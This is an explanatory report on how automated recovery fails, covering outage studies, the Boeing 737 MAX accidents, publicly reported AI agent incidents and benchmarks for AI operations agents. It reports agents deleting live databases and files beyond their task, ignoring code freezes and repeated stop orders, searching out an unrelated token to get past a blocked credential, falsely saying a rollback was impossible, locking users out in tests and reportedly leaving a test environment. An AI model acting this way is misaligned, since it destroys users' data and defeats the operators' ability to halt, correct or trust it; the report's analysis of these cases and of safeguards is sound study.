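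The 75% figure is also weaker evidence about self-healing than it looks. The search terms included "alert" and "CI/CD" (software that tests and releases new code), and an alert can work as intended even though a person then has to fix the fault. The study also has no comparison group. People presumably have to resolve nearly every incident in a service without automation, so a figure of 75% is compatible with automation that saves a lot of work.

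Aldea's *Understanding Software Failures Through Incident Report Analysis*, a student project at Delft University of Technology, used a language model to classify 348 reports from the same collection. The model was a little over 80% accurate on 34 reports that people had also labelled. Software changes caused 54% of the incidents, and these were more likely than the rest to need manual recovery. Aldea suggests this was because automatic recovery was missing or inadequate. Another possible reason is that restarts and failovers, which automation handles well, do not help when every copy of the software has the same new bug.

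### Flawed recovery in 597 outages

*Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?* (Gunawi, Hao and colleagues, 2016) used 1,247 news stories and postmortems about 597 outages at 32 internet services between 2009 and 2015 to study why services with so much spare equipment still went down. Spare equipment helps only if software notices the failure, the failover code works and the backup works. The study found failures of each kind among the outages.

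In some incidents, nothing detected the fault until it had spread, as when expiring certificates caused a backlog of work. In others, the failover code could not start the backup generators. One failover moved work to another data centre, but the caches there were empty and the databases behind them were overloaded. Backups sometimes failed along with the main equipment because both ran the same faulty software.

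Recovery could also create the overload. Google's App Engine, a service that runs customers' applications, once responded to heavy traffic by automatically sending part of it to a test of whether visitors were human. Programs that were given the test tried again, which increased the traffic.

Gunawi and colleagues give no count of outages that flawed recovery caused or prolonged, but their other numbers set a rough upper limit for recovery storms, in which recovery itself overloads the system. Overload played a part in 31 of the 242 outages with a reported cause. Flawed recovery was one of four sources of overload, along with users' requests, software upgrades and wrong settings. If the researchers labeled every recovery storm as overload, such storms contributed to at most 13% of the 242 outages. That figure does not include failovers that did not work.

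Only 24% of the outages came with a description of the fix. Rollback accounted for 8% of those fixes, perhaps because the news seldom covers outages that a rollback resolves within minutes.

### How many outages sustained themselves

Huang and colleagues found 22 self-sustaining outages at 11 organisations, 21 of them by searching hundreds of public incident reports. At least four of AWS's 15 major outages over a decade were self-sustaining.

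The paper's table gives a duration for 18 of the outages. The shortest lasted about ten minutes, the longest lasted more than three days, and the median was about 5.6 hours. (The paper's text gives the minimum as 1.5 hours, but the table lists two shorter outages.) Retries sustained more than half of the outages, and engineers directly reduced the load in more than 55%. Automation appears among the remedies only once, for a failure of Azure's DNS service in April 2021 that lasted 69 minutes.

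The count may be too high, because some reports were too vague to establish that the outage had sustained itself. Huang and colleagues marked those cases as only plausible. The count may also be too low, because they looked for signs such as growing queues and load shedding. Farahbakhsh and colleagues point out that earlier work on metastable failures leaves out those that do not show up as overload, and this search could have missed them.

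### Successful repairs leave no report

We can't calculate automation's failure rate from these studies, because they all cover only published incidents, and nobody writes a postmortem when software restarts a crashed program within seconds.

The size of this effect depends on what companies choose to publish. Let p be the share of faults that need a person, a the chance that a company publishes a report on such a fault, and b the chance that it publishes one on a fault that automation repaired. Then:

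share of published incidents with human intervention = pa ÷ (pa + (1 − p)b)

Suppose a company has 10,000 faults. Automation repairs 9,950 of them, and people have to intervene in the other 50. If the company publishes reports on 30 of the faults that needed people and 10 of those that didn't, people will have intervened in 75% of its published incidents but only 0.5% of its faults. If it published a different selection, the figure for published incidents could still be 75% even if people had intervened in 5% or 50% of all faults.

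A company can avoid the problem by counting every repair. *Large Scale Studies of Memory, Storage, and Network Failures* (2019) gives such figures for Facebook's network in April 2018. Automated repair fixed 99.7% of failures in the switches that connect the servers in a rack, and 99.5% in the switches that link the racks. For core devices, which connect whole data centres, it fixed 75%. If the software could not fix a device, it called a technician.

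People had to deal with about three in a thousand rack-switch failures and one in four core failures. They took over far more often on the devices whose repairs had the highest priority, roughly as Bainbridge predicted. The figures cover a single month and mostly familiar faults, since four causes made up about 91% of the failures the software handled. They also do not measure how often an automatic repair did harm.

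*Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) notes the same distortion in self-sustaining outages, which it describes as rare among failures in general but surprisingly common among widely reported ones.

Reporting bias also affects a recent study of AI agents. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (2026) examined public reports about 50 harnesses and runtimes, the programs that run a language model as an agent. It found 128 reports of recovery features in real use. The feature fully recovered the agent's work in 19 of them, partly recovered it in 54 and failed in 45, with 10 unclear. Resuming from a saved checkpoint worked fully in only one of 27 reports. Typically, users had to delete old locks by hand before the agent would resume, or it resumed without its settings. Few users would report a checkpoint that worked, and the paper calls this public record "a record of incidents".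 The 15% rate of full recovery therefore doesn't measure how well the features work, just as the 75% figure doesn't measure how well self-healing works.

### What happens when people take over

Gunawi and colleagues attribute 14 outages at least partly to human error, about 4% of their labels for known causes. In one, an operator returned repaired storage machines to service without switching on their protection, and an accidental reformat wiped them. In another, recovery took longer because on-call staff had too little training in a particular kind of power failure. The figure probably understates human error during takeovers, because public reports so often leave out the repair work.

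Engineers seem to do better when the automation reports what is wrong. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that they resolved incidents faster when an automatic monitor had raised the alarm than when a person had. The monitors' alerts often linked to a troubleshooting guide, which in one example made it immediately clear that an application's secret keys had expired. But monitors mostly catch faults that somebody anticipated, and those are probably easier to fix anyway.

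Experiments can separate the effect of automation from the difficulty of the fault, because the experimenters decide when the automation fails. In an early experiment, an expert system took over part of a navigation task and then stopped working. People who understood the situation poorly made decisions more slowly afterwards. How much control they had kept while the system was running strongly affected how well they understood the situation.

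*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* divided a simulated control task into monitoring, producing options, choosing one and carrying it out. Thirty people did the task with a computer handling different combinations of these steps. While the computer worked, they benefited most from having it carry out the actions. When it failed, those who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered less well.

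Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments of this kind in a meta-analysis in 2014. With more automation, routine performance improved and workload tended to fall, but people understood the situation less well and performed worse after a failure. The harm was most likely once the software began to select actions instead of only helping people interpret information. Self-healing automation goes further and usually carries out the action too.

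These results show the direction of the effect, but an operations team can't use them to estimate its size. Participants in such experiments have usually learned the task recently and work alone. Engineers may have known their system for years and can call colleagues, but that system is far more complicated than a laboratory task, and they may not have done the repair by hand for months.

The same boundary may matter when AI advises people. In his conference talk *The Ironies of A^2 I^2*, J. Paul Reed, who manages incident operations at the financial company Chime, summarised a 2025 study of nurses. By his account, nurses performed 53% to 67% better with AI predictions than without them when the predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading. Their results varied less when the AI gave an explanation but no recommendation.

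Reed also described an incident in which engineers asked an AI to translate a feature from the programming language Java into Go. They used the AI because they knew little Go, so they also had trouble reviewing its work. The new code caused a second incident. Reed estimated that this made the original incident two to three times longer, but acknowledged that he could not prove it. He thought it would have helped to tell the person coordinating the response, who could have looked for someone who knew Go.

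### The Boeing 737 MAX accidents

Aviation investigators reconstruct pilots' failed attempts to take over from automation almost second by second. Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed after automation repeatedly overrode their pilots. Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157.

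The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they sat further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS to counter this by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Two sensors measured the angle between the wings and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor read much too high, MCAS could push the nose down in normal flight whenever the flaps were up and the autopilot was off.

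Pilots could interrupt MCAS with thumb switches that moved the stabiliser electrically. But if the false reading continued, MCAS started again five seconds after they released the switches, and each new command could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees. Boeing had limited the size of each command but not the number. If a pilot reversed only 2 degrees of each full command, the stabiliser would have moved a net 2.5 degrees after five commands. Matsunobu's rule for databases, "Do not repeat failover", would have prevented the repeated commands if applied to MCAS.

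On the Lion Air aircraft, the sensor read about 21 degrees too high. Indonesian investigators traced this to a faulty calibration during an earlier repair. The aircraft had flown to Jakarta with the same problem the night before the crash. That crew, who had a third pilot in the cockpit, stopped the unwanted movements with the cutout switches, which disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor. They adjusted the stabiliser with a hand-turned wheel for the rest of the flight and landed safely. Their entry in the aircraft's log did not mention the switches.

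The captain of the next morning's flight corrected MCAS more than 20 times but never used the cutout switches. He then handed the controls to the first officer, whose corrections were too small, and the aircraft dived into the sea. The pilots were fully qualified, but Boeing had not described MCAS in their manual.

After that crash, Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration told pilots to use the cutout switches if the stabiliser kept moving by itself. The Ethiopian crew did so about 35 seconds after MCAS first pushed the nose down, and the next automatic command had no effect.

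However, MCAS had already moved the stabiliser a long way towards nose-down. On the previous generation of 737s, one of the two cutout switches disconnected only the automatic commands. On the MAX, either one also disconnected the pilots' electric thumb switches, which left only the hand wheel. The engines were still near take-off power, and as the aircraft gained speed, the force of the air on the tail increased. The first officer tried the wheel and reported that it was not working.

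About two and a half minutes after the crew used the cutout switches, the flight recorder showed the thumb switches moving the stabiliser again, which implies that the crew had turned the electric motor back on. They made two brief corrections. Five seconds after the second, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft hit the ground less than half a minute later.

The cutout switches stopped the automation but did not undo what it had already done, and they disabled the thumb switches, which were the easiest way to undo it. AWS could leave its DNS records frozen for days in October 2025 because the last plan still worked. The aircraft could not keep flying for long with its stabiliser where MCAS had left it. Boeing's instructions said that pilots could use the thumb switches to relieve the forces before using the cutout switches, but the crew would have had to remember that order while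 a stall warning shook the captain's control column and the instruments showed different speeds.

Investigators differed over how much the crew could have done. The Ethiopian team blamed MCAS in its report. The US National Transportation Safety Board agreed that MCAS played a central part, but argued that the crew could still have recovered by following existing procedures and reducing engine power.

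The board had earlier criticised how Boeing predicted pilots' reactions. Boeing's simulator tests included the unwanted stabiliser movement but not the warnings that a failed sensor would also set off. A US House committee later found that Boeing had assumed pilots would respond within four seconds, even though one of its test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic.

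The redesigned MCAS that US regulators approved in November 2020 compares both angle-of-attack sensors and does not act if they disagree. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling back on the control column. Regulators also required pilots to practise in a simulator before flying the MAX again.

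## Have AI agents repeated these failures?

MCAS could do only one kind of damage because it could only move the stabiliser. An AI agent, a language model with tools that let it act, can run almost any command its access permits. Since mid-2025, people have reported agents deleting databases, tens of thousands of files and a finished television season. Most of these were coding agents, which write and run programs for a developer. AI operations agents, which diagnose and change running systems, use the same kinds of models and tools, so they could plausibly fail in the same ways.

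### Replit's code freeze

Replit runs a website where people build software by telling an AI agent what they want. In July 2025 the agent deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, a software investor. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period when nothing is supposed to change, but the agent still had access to the live database while it worked on the development side of the project.

In posts quoted by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that the agent had said a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. But the rollback worked. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* still describes him as unable to roll back, but also reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company had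 backups.

An AI agent can talk an engineer out of attempting a repair, which Puppet could not do, although it could restart Reddit's autoscaler. If Lemkin had believed Replit's agent, he would have given up on data that he could easily recover. In response, Replit separated development databases from live ones, improved its rollback system and added a planning-only mode for the agent.

### Amazon's Kiro

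In mid-December 2025, customers in part of mainland China lost access to AWS's Cost Explorer, which shows their spending. The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* cites four people familiar with the matter, who said the interruption lasted 13 hours. By their account, engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees said that Amazon's AI tools had the same permissions as the operators using them. The engineers had made the change without a second person's approval, which Amazon normally requires.

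Amazon replied the next day that the cause was user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It called the interruption brief but didn't say how long it lasted, and said no customer had asked about it. It had already told the Financial Times that Kiro requests authorisation by default, but that this engineer had broader permissions than expected.

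The two accounts are more compatible than Amazon's tone suggests, since Amazon did not deny that Kiro made the change. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same role could have deleted the environment by hand, so removing the AI would have left the faulty permissions in place. But Amazon did not argue that an engineer would have chosen to delete it. Its main remedy, mandatory peer review for access to live systems, would help whether an engineer or an AI was making the change.

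They also disagree about another incident. Employees told the Financial Times that an older Amazon tool, Q Developer, had been involved in a disruption a few months earlier. Amazon told the newspaper that "both instances" were user error and that the earlier one did not affect a customer-facing AWS service. In its reply, Amazon then called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements can be true if the earlier disruption was internal or outside AWS.

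A similar dispute followed in March 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that an internal Amazon document listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, and that the reference disappeared before a staff meeting about the incidents. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI had not caused it. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) links a failure of the company's shopping website to "inaccurate advice" that an agent had taken from an old wiki. An agent that only gives advice can therefore contribute to an outage if people follow that advice.

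### An agent that kept deleting email

Summer Yue leads research on AI alignment and safety at Meta's Superintelligence Labs. In February 2026 she connected OpenClaw, an agent running on her Mac mini, to her email. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. This had worked well on a small test inbox, but the agent began deleting messages from her real inbox without asking.

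Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's posts and a screenshot of her conversation with the agent. Yue asked the agent what it was doing at 6:00 p.m. She told it not to do that a minute later, told it to stop at 6:02 and repeated the order in capitals at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, including one with a note to "keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. Her post drew close to 10 million views, according to Fortune (2026).

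Yue said the large inbox had triggered compaction, a process that shortens a long conversation so that the model can keep working. The shortened version left out her instruction to wait. That explains the first deletions, but not why the agent disobeyed later orders.

Dataconomy reports the loss of more than 200 emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that the agent "attempted" to delete emails. The agent's notes in the screenshot mention moving messages to the trash, so Yue may have been able to recover them.

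### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On 24 April 2026 an AI agent deleted PocketOS's live database in nine seconds. PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings. The agent was running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in the coding tool Cursor. According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane, it was doing a routine task in a test copy of the system when it found that a credential did not match. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, or virtual disk, at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. To delete the volume, which held the live database, it searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file.

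Railway's API, the interface through which programs send it commands, carried out the deletion without asking for confirmation, whereas its dashboard would have allowed 48 hours to undo the same action. The deletion also erased the backups that Railway stored in the volume, and the newest backup Crane could restore was three months old. More than 30 hours later, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data. Customers were arriving to pick up cars, and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild the records from payments, calendars and emails.

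Railway then recovered the data, "apparently in full", according to Tom's Hardware. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the company keeps off-site copies in case of disaster. The deletion had made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard. Railway now holds all deleted data for 48 hours, no matter how the command is sent, and also delays deleting the backups.

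The credential was almost certainly a Railway token. Crane and Abdelwahab both describe one and print the same command, which went to Railway's own address. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, describes an AWS key instead. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know it could delete anything. He complains that every Railway token has full power. Abdelwahab replies that narrower ones existed, but that the token creation process didn't make the choice clear. A token limited to the test environment should have stopped this deletion. But Crane also wanted to limit what a program could do, and the narrower tokens Abdelwahab lists mostly limit where it can act.

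Railway's chief executive told Crane that the deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible". Another customer had lost a volume through the same command 11 days earlier. In the support forum thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee explained that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard.

Customers have also reported trouble with an agent that Railway built into its own service. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, the forum user johanstivenrengifo reported that the agent, when asked to analyse a connection error, deleted the database and its disk and set up an empty replacement. In May 2026, danniel-porto described a second case in *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!*. Asked why a database had crashed, the agent suggested that the disk might be corrupted, and the user believed it had then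 erased the data. Railway's support bot replied that the user's screenshots showed the changes marked "Discarded", so they had never taken effect. Railway's agent is supposed to hold destructive changes until a user reviews them, which may have saved this database.

### Files and a television season

In September 2026 a developer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to rebuild a test folder without touching the original files. The agent deleted 48,218 of them in 103 seconds, according to a Reddit post covered in TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. The post is no longer on Reddit.

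InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) explains how the agent deleted the developer's working files while clearing out a test folder. The folder contained 614 entries that looked like ordinary folders but pointed to the working files, and the agent followed them and deleted what it found. It removed about 55,550 files, only about 7,300 of which it was supposed to delete. Git, the program that kept the files' history, could still list thousands of file names, but the agent had deleted the saved contents needed to restore them. The agent then told the developer to stop and read its message because it had broken something.

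In October, news outlets reported that an AI agent had deleted the final cut of an entire season of a Swedish reality competition (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*). According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, the agent was working without supervision and had access to the production server. TechRadar reported in *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show* that the loss of "hundreds of days" of work postponed the premiere of *The Challenge*. The evidence is thinner than in the PocketOS case, where the customer and the host each published an account.

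Two other reports, both from Tom's Hardware, describe agents deleting files on developers' own computers. In *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*, the agent mistook the user's home directory for a temporary backup and wiped it while trying to undo an earlier error. *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes a deletion that happened during a test of the safeguards meant to prevent it.

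### Claude Opus 4 in testing

In May 2025 Anthropic reported that an AI model had deliberately locked people out of systems, though only in tests. The system card for Claude Opus 4, the safety report released with the model, describes scenarios in which the model found evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users. The model had access to a command line and instructions to do things like "take initiative". It often took drastic action, which sometimes included locking users out of systems it could reach or sending evidence to journalists and the police.

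Anthropic designed these scenarios and the instructions encouraged bold action, so they are weak evidence of how often a model would do this in ordinary work. But an operations agent might well have a command line, administrative rights and an instruction to act on its own. A mistaken belief that someone was doing wrong would then be enough for it to do the same. An engineer who logs in at night with an emergency account, switches off monitoring and deletes logs to free disk space could look like an intruder. This is a guess by analogy, and no published incident is known to have happened this way.

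### How many of these were lockouts?

The table sorts the main cases by the form of lockout they most resemble.

| Form of lockout | Case | Could people repair the damage? |
|---|---|---|
| Reversing an operator's change | None of these cases | |
| Keeping a failure going | Yue's email | Only after she reached the computer |
| Cutting off access | Claude Opus 4 | Not through the access it had removed, but only in tests |
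| Making a change that people can't safely reverse | Replit | Yes, although the agent said they could not |
| Making a change that people can't safely reverse | AWS Cost Explorer | Yes, after 13 hours |
| Making a change that people can't safely reverse | PocketOS | Only Railway could, days later |
| Making a change that people can't safely reverse | 48,218 working files | Not from the Git history on that computer |
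| Making a change that people can't safely reverse | Swedish television season | Reportedly not |

In most of these cases, an agent destroyed data. Few are lockouts in the strict sense, where automation stops operators from making a repair or keeping it in place. The Claude Opus 4 tests qualify. Yue's case comes close because the agent kept doing damage while she tried to stop it, although she was managing her own email rather than repairing a service. PocketOS needed Railway's help to restore its recent data, but the agent did not obstruct the recovery after deleting the data.

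In three of the cases, the data only appeared to be lost. Lemkin's rollback worked, PocketOS's data survived at Railway, and danniel-porto's deletion seems never to have happened. These cases are a reason to check with the host before accepting an agent's or a dashboard's report that nothing is left.

A larger collection might not change the proportions. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells security software for AI systems, and its count doesn't show how often agents work safely. Deletions are also more newsworthy than an agent restarting the wrong program for an hour, so lockouts could easily be under-reported.

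### What carries over from older automation

AI agents' failures most clearly resemble the infrastructure failures in their speed. Reddit's autoscaler removed hundreds of servers in 16 seconds, and the PocketOS agent took nine seconds to make its single deletion. At a steady pace, the developer who lost 48,218 files would have lost about 28,000 of them in the first minute. Watching an agent work gives little protection against damage this fast.

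Overly wide permissions have also contributed to incidents with AI agents. At PocketOS, one command could remove both a live disk and the backups stored on it, much as one automatic deletion had removed both of UniSuper's running copies. The agent's token was valid, so it did not have to bypass any security measure at Railway. Amazon also attributes the Kiro incident to a role with too many permissions.

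Older automation often acted on a wrong diagnosis, as Azure's did when it treated a date bug as a hardware fault. The agent at PocketOS responded to a mismatched credential by deleting a disk, and Railway's agent reportedly did the same when asked about a connection error. In both cases the proposed fix was far more drastic than the problem required. The agent that took advice from an old wiki relied on outdated information, as did Reddit's autoscaler when it read a register that engineers were abandoning.

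The evidence for conflicts between several writers is weaker. None of these cases involved an agent and an engineer repeatedly undoing each other's changes, as Puppet undid the work of Reddit's engineers. But the conditions for such a conflict exist. Agents often use their operators' credentials, and Railway's API handled the agent's command just as it would have handled one from a person or a script. A host that can't distinguish an agent's commands from a person's can't give priority to the person's.

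Holds, or instructions not to act, have also failed with AI agents, as they did with earlier automation. Lemkin's code freeze and Yue's instruction to wait didn't stop the agents, just as a "retain" mark didn't stop Microsoft's automation, which failed to apply it because of a bug. The agents' holds existed only as text that the model was supposed to follow. Crane had also written safety rules into his project, and he concluded that such rules are advice and that enforcement has to come from the systems an agent acts on.

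### What is different about agents

Puppet could start the autoscaler, and the autoscaler could terminate servers. Programs like these have few enough commands to list them all, which is the first step of the method that Entropic Thoughts applied to AWS's DNS programs. Such a list is much harder to make for an agent with a command line, because it must include every program on the machine and every service for which the agent can find a credential. Crane could not have listed "delete the live database" among the agent's actions, because he did not know that the domain token allowed it.

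Good behaviour on earlier tasks is also weaker evidence of reliability than it looks. The developer who lost 48,218 files had given Claude Code 11 recovery tasks, and the first ten went well. If an agent fails each task independently with probability p, it completes ten in a row with probability (1 − p)¹⁰. That probability is 35% at a failure rate of 10% and about 5% at a failure rate of 26%, so ten successes cannot rule out a failure rate that is too high for a live system.

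The real position is worse, because tasks differ. The eleventh task involved 614 disguised pointers. Yue's agent behaved well until her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction. Conventional automation also has hidden conditions. The race at AWS, for example, needed an unusual delay to appear. But engineers could reproduce that race in a formal model of a few short programs, and nobody has a comparable model of a language model's behaviour.

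Agents also look for other ways to finish a task when something blocks them, which is useful when a file is missing but dangerous when the obstacle is a safeguard. A script that met PocketOS's mismatched credential would normally have stopped with an error, but the agent looked for another credential. According to TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that two of its models had left a test environment and broken into another company's systems.

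AI agents take orders as text, which makes them easy to use but can also cause attempts to stop them to fail. Yue's messages went to the same agent that was deleting her emails. Crane cites a December 2025 incident in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the message, then ran more commands. A Cursor employee attributed this to a critical bug in the mode meant to restrict the agent to planning.

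Unlike Puppet, however, an agent can read a note. Reddit's engineers had no way to tell Puppet to leave the autoscaler off until they had finished moving servers. An agent could understand that instruction, including when the hold ends, which engineers find hard to express as an expiry time. It could also notice a colleague's message that the work was taking longer than planned. The cases above show that this ability is unreliable.

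An agent can also explain what it did. The agent that deleted the 48,218 files told the developer about the damage, which gave the developer a chance to stop working and protect what was left. AWS's engineers, by contrast, needed 50 minutes to trace their outage to DNS.

These explanations need checking, since Lemkin's agent was wrong about the rollback. When Crane asked his agent why it had deleted the volume, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment, and it listed the rules it had broken. Crane treats this as a confession, but it is better understood as text the model produced afterwards in answer to an angry question. It may be accurate, and it fits the command Railway received, but it isn't a record of what led to the deletion. Logs of the agent's commands are stronger evidence.

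### Should agents respond first?

At most companies that run online services, engineers take turns being on call, so an alert can wake them at any hour. Tane (2026), in *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, argues that AI agents should respond first. He points out that companies set their alerts to go off rarely because human attention is scarce. An agent could investigate every small oddity, such as a queue slightly longer than usual for that day of the week, before it becomes an outage. It would dismiss false alarms, fix what it could and call an engineer only for new problems, with the evidence already collected.

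Part of this already happens. In Anthropic's *Claude on call*, an engineer describes getting a 10 p.m. message about roughly 44 tests that were not running on a new service. He would once have spent about an hour on the problem, but he asked Claude, which traced it to a feature someone had switched on that morning. Both Anthropic and Tane have a commercial interest here, since Anthropic sells Claude and Tane is building a company around his idea. Trying an agent on a missing software test is also safer than trying it on a failing database.

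Lorin Hochstein, who writes the blog Surfing Complexity, responded the day after Tane's essay appeared. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) accepts that agents will fix many incidents. He treats operations as a control problem and cites Ashby's law, which holds that a controller must be complex enough to handle all the states its system can enter. An agent's complexity therefore helps it handle many kinds of fault, but also makes it hard for people to predict. Hochstein doubts that better models will solve this, because they may become more capable without becoming more like the colleagues whose behaviour engineers know how to interpret.

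He predicts that agents will one day meet an incident they can't handle, try to fix it anyway and make it worse. People who step in later will have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents have done to it. He can imagine people fighting agents that keep attempting repairs.

Tane and Hochstein differ most over what an agent does when it reaches the limit of its ability. Tane expects it to call a person, while Hochstein expects it to make more attempts first. The published cases mostly support Hochstein, because the agents at Replit and PocketOS did not ask before deleting a database. Abdelwahab also writes that an agent that has made a mistake tends to keep going where a person would stop and ask for help. But when an agent does ask, there is no incident to report, and the agent that deleted 48,218 files did stop and tell its user. Hochstein's main example also comes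 from a security test, in which the models were working on a hacking challenge rather than an outage.

Tane and Hochstein also imagine agents with different permissions. In most of Tane's essay, the agent ends its investigation with a pull request, a proposed code change that an engineer accepts or rejects. If the agent could act only this way, an engineer would have to approve each in a series of failed repairs, and the fight Hochstein describes could hardly begin. Hochstein assumes that agents will act without human intervention, since otherwise they couldn't fix anything while people sleep. Tane's diagram also allows for this, with an agent's fix going through either a pull request or "automation".

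Approving fixes could take up most of an engineer's day. Tane wants thousands of checks where a team now runs fifty. Suppose these lead to 200 proposed fixes a day and 1% are harmful. An engineer then has to find two bad changes among 198 good ones, which takes more than six and a half hours at two minutes each. This work, which Tane calls "judgement, not archaeology", also requires knowledge the engineer may lack. In the incident Reed described, an engineer who didn't know Go well approved Go code written by AI.

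Tane suggests that a team start small by picking its noisiest alert, giving an agent read-only access and comparing the agent's conclusions with the engineers' for two weeks. This is a safe way to learn whether agents can dismiss false alarms, but the team would learn almost nothing about the incident Hochstein fears, because an alert that everyone ignores is the least likely to lead to one.

Both could turn out to be right. Suppose agents fix 95 of every 100 incidents and save an hour of engineers' time on each, but make the other five worse. The agents still save time overall unless each failure adds more than 19 hours of work. If each failure added 10 hours, a company looking at its average would be pleased, even though the extra work would come during its hardest outages. Its engineers would also be out of practice when they handled those five incidents, because the agents had handled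 the other 95.

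## Can an AI operations agent be made to hold back, ask or undo?

The software around the model partly determines whether an agent that reaches its limit calls a person or keeps trying. This software can refuse a command, send it to a person for approval or reverse it afterwards. Since 2025, researchers have tested several such safeguards, nearly always on small practice systems.

### From alert to action

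An AI operations agent starts with an alert, such as a rise in failed payments. The survey *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes what follows as a loop. The agent chooses something to look at, such as a log or a recent software release, and updates its list of possible causes. It then decides whether to run another query, run a test, make a repair, call a person or stop.

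The survey gives the example of a payment service whose new release keeps too much data in memory. The service slows down, other programs retry their requests, and customers wait. Restarting the service may help for a while, but only rolling back the release removes the fault. An agent that stopped after the restart would have cleared the alert without fixing the cause.

Zhao and colleagues also sort agents by what they may do without a new human decision. Of 22 systems from the research literature, 14 only advise and six choose their own queries but change nothing. None was at the next level, where an agent makes changes that a person has approved. The remaining two make certain changes by themselves: Nissist, which 20 on-call engineers tried on five incidents, and the system that Chen, Pan and colleagues describe in *STRATUS* (2025). Zhao and colleagues found no controlled measurement of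 either system's results in production.

The audit does not cover every commercial product, so some deployed agents may have more authority than the ones it examined. But a separate review, *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), similarly found good evidence for agents that read and diagnose, and much less for agents that change anything.

### Scores on recent tests

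In *SREGym*, Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) gave agents 90 problems on live Kubernetes systems. Agents had to explain the cause of each failure and then repair it within 30 minutes. A language model graded the explanation, and software checked whether the system had recovered. Each agent tried every problem three times, both with and without unrelated minor faults as distractions.

| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Successful repair | Both | Both, with distractions |
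|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 75.6% | 60.7% | 53.7% |
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 78.5% | 54.8% | 39.6% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 63.7% | 53.3% | 45.9% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 40.4% | 27.4% | 26.7% |

These models were current in spring 2026, and newer ones would probably do better. The agents did much worse on 13 problems of kinds missing from earlier tests. On these, Claude Code got both parts right 28.2% of the time and Codex 15.4%. In one problem, a disk occasionally returned errors. In the runs the researchers examined, Claude Code and Stratus blamed the application and never proposed checking the disk. Other problems were self-sustaining outages. The researchers created one by setting programs to give up after 50 milliseconds and retry up to 30 times, then briefly slowing the processors under heavy traffic. No agent identified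 both conditions that together caused such an outage.

When agents misdiagnosed a problem, their repairs still succeeded 22% to 62% of the time, depending on the agent and the distractions. Without distractions, Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 made an average of 3.8 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a correct one. Hochstein worries about this kind of persistence, although here it usually worked. SREGym gives agents no credit for asking a person, so an agent that recognised its confusion and stopped would fail.

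Another test, ORCA-bench, measures what difference it makes to give agents the source code. According to Zhao and colleagues, it changed every measure.

### Deciding whether to act

A safeguard can make "leave it alone" and "call someone" into choices that the agent weighs against each repair. Dai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems*, express this as a search for the policy π, or rule for choosing actions, that fixes the most incidents without exceeding a limit on harm:

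maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ ε

E is the expected value, sₜ is the state of the system at step t, and aₜ is the action taken. The reward r is 1 for a repair that works, 0 for a partial repair or a call to a person, and negative for a repair that fails or does damage. The cost c is 1 for a failed or damaging repair and 0 otherwise. The factor γ gives later steps less weight, and the operator sets the limit ε.

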